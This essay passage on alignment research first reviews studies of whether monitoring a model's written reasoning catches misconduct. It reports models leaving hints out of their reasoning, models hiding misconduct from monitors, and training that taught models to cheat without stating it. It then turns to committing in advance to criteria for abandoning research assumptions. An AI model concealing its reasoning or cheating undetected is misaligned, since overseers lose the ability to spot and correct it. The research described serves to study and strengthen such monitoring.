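Language models now often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it for signs of misconduct. The simplest version of this safeguard assumes that the text shows how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

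In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to a question and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 percent, so the assumption that a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer was false as stated.

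Researchers replaced the assumption with a conditional claim. A model can leave a hint out of its reasoning because it can use the hint without writing anything down. But if a harmful task is too hard to do without writing down intermediate steps, some of those steps should appear in the text. Monitoring should therefore work better as the task gets harder for the model. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found support for this prediction in 2025. When the misconduct required written reasoning, models struggled to hide it from a monitor without substantial help.

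The revised claim is narrower because it doesn't cover harm that a model can do without writing anything down, and the range of such harm grows as models improve. Developers also have to avoid training models to make their reasoning look good. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for stating its intention to cheat could teach it to cheat without saying so. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. A developer who relies on written reasoning therefore has to measure whether the condition still holds for each new model.

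### Deciding in advance when to stop

People find it hard to abandon a project they chose themselves. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students divide money between parts of a company. Those who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's choice. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw compared ways to reduce this tendency. One that worked was to have people set a minimum target beforehand, knowing that missing it would mean changing course.

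A field experiment by Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020) came closer to the conditions of research. They gave 116 Italian start-ups business training and taught half of them to state hypotheses and decide in advance what results would count against them. These founders were more likely to switch to a different idea, and their companies performed better. Start-ups get clearer feedback than alignment theorists, though, because they can see whether customers pay.

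Scientists can also commit to a test before seeing its result. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish whatever the study finds. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The first hypothesis succeeded in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, which would explain part of the difference. But when nearly every published hypothesis succeeds, researchers have few reasons to revise their assumptions.

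Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on alignment research, but the cases suggest that a useful commitment would include the assumption being tested, the result that would count against it, and what the team would do next. For example, before training a sparse autoencoder, a team could have written down that it would stop using them for detection if a linear probe did better on unfamiliar requests. Researchers also need to know what else depends on the assumption. Christiano's practice of adding an assumption only after failing without it provides a record of this, as do the blank evidence boxes in the debate safety case.

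Publishing the failure matters as well. DeepMind's report included the baselines and the size of the gap, so other teams could learn from the results and critics could answer that DeepMind had tested the wrong use. They could learn little from MIRI's announcement except that MIRI had lost hope. A group may have good reasons to keep its results private, but it could still ask a few outsiders to review why a project failed.

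Failing to confirm an assumption by a deadline doesn't show that it is false. A seventeenth-century astronomer who gave himself ten years to detect the apparent movement of the stars caused by the Earth's orbit would have failed, but he would have been wrong to conclude that the Earth stands still. He could reasonably have stopped looking and recorded how precise his instruments were, so that someone with a better telescope would know where to start.
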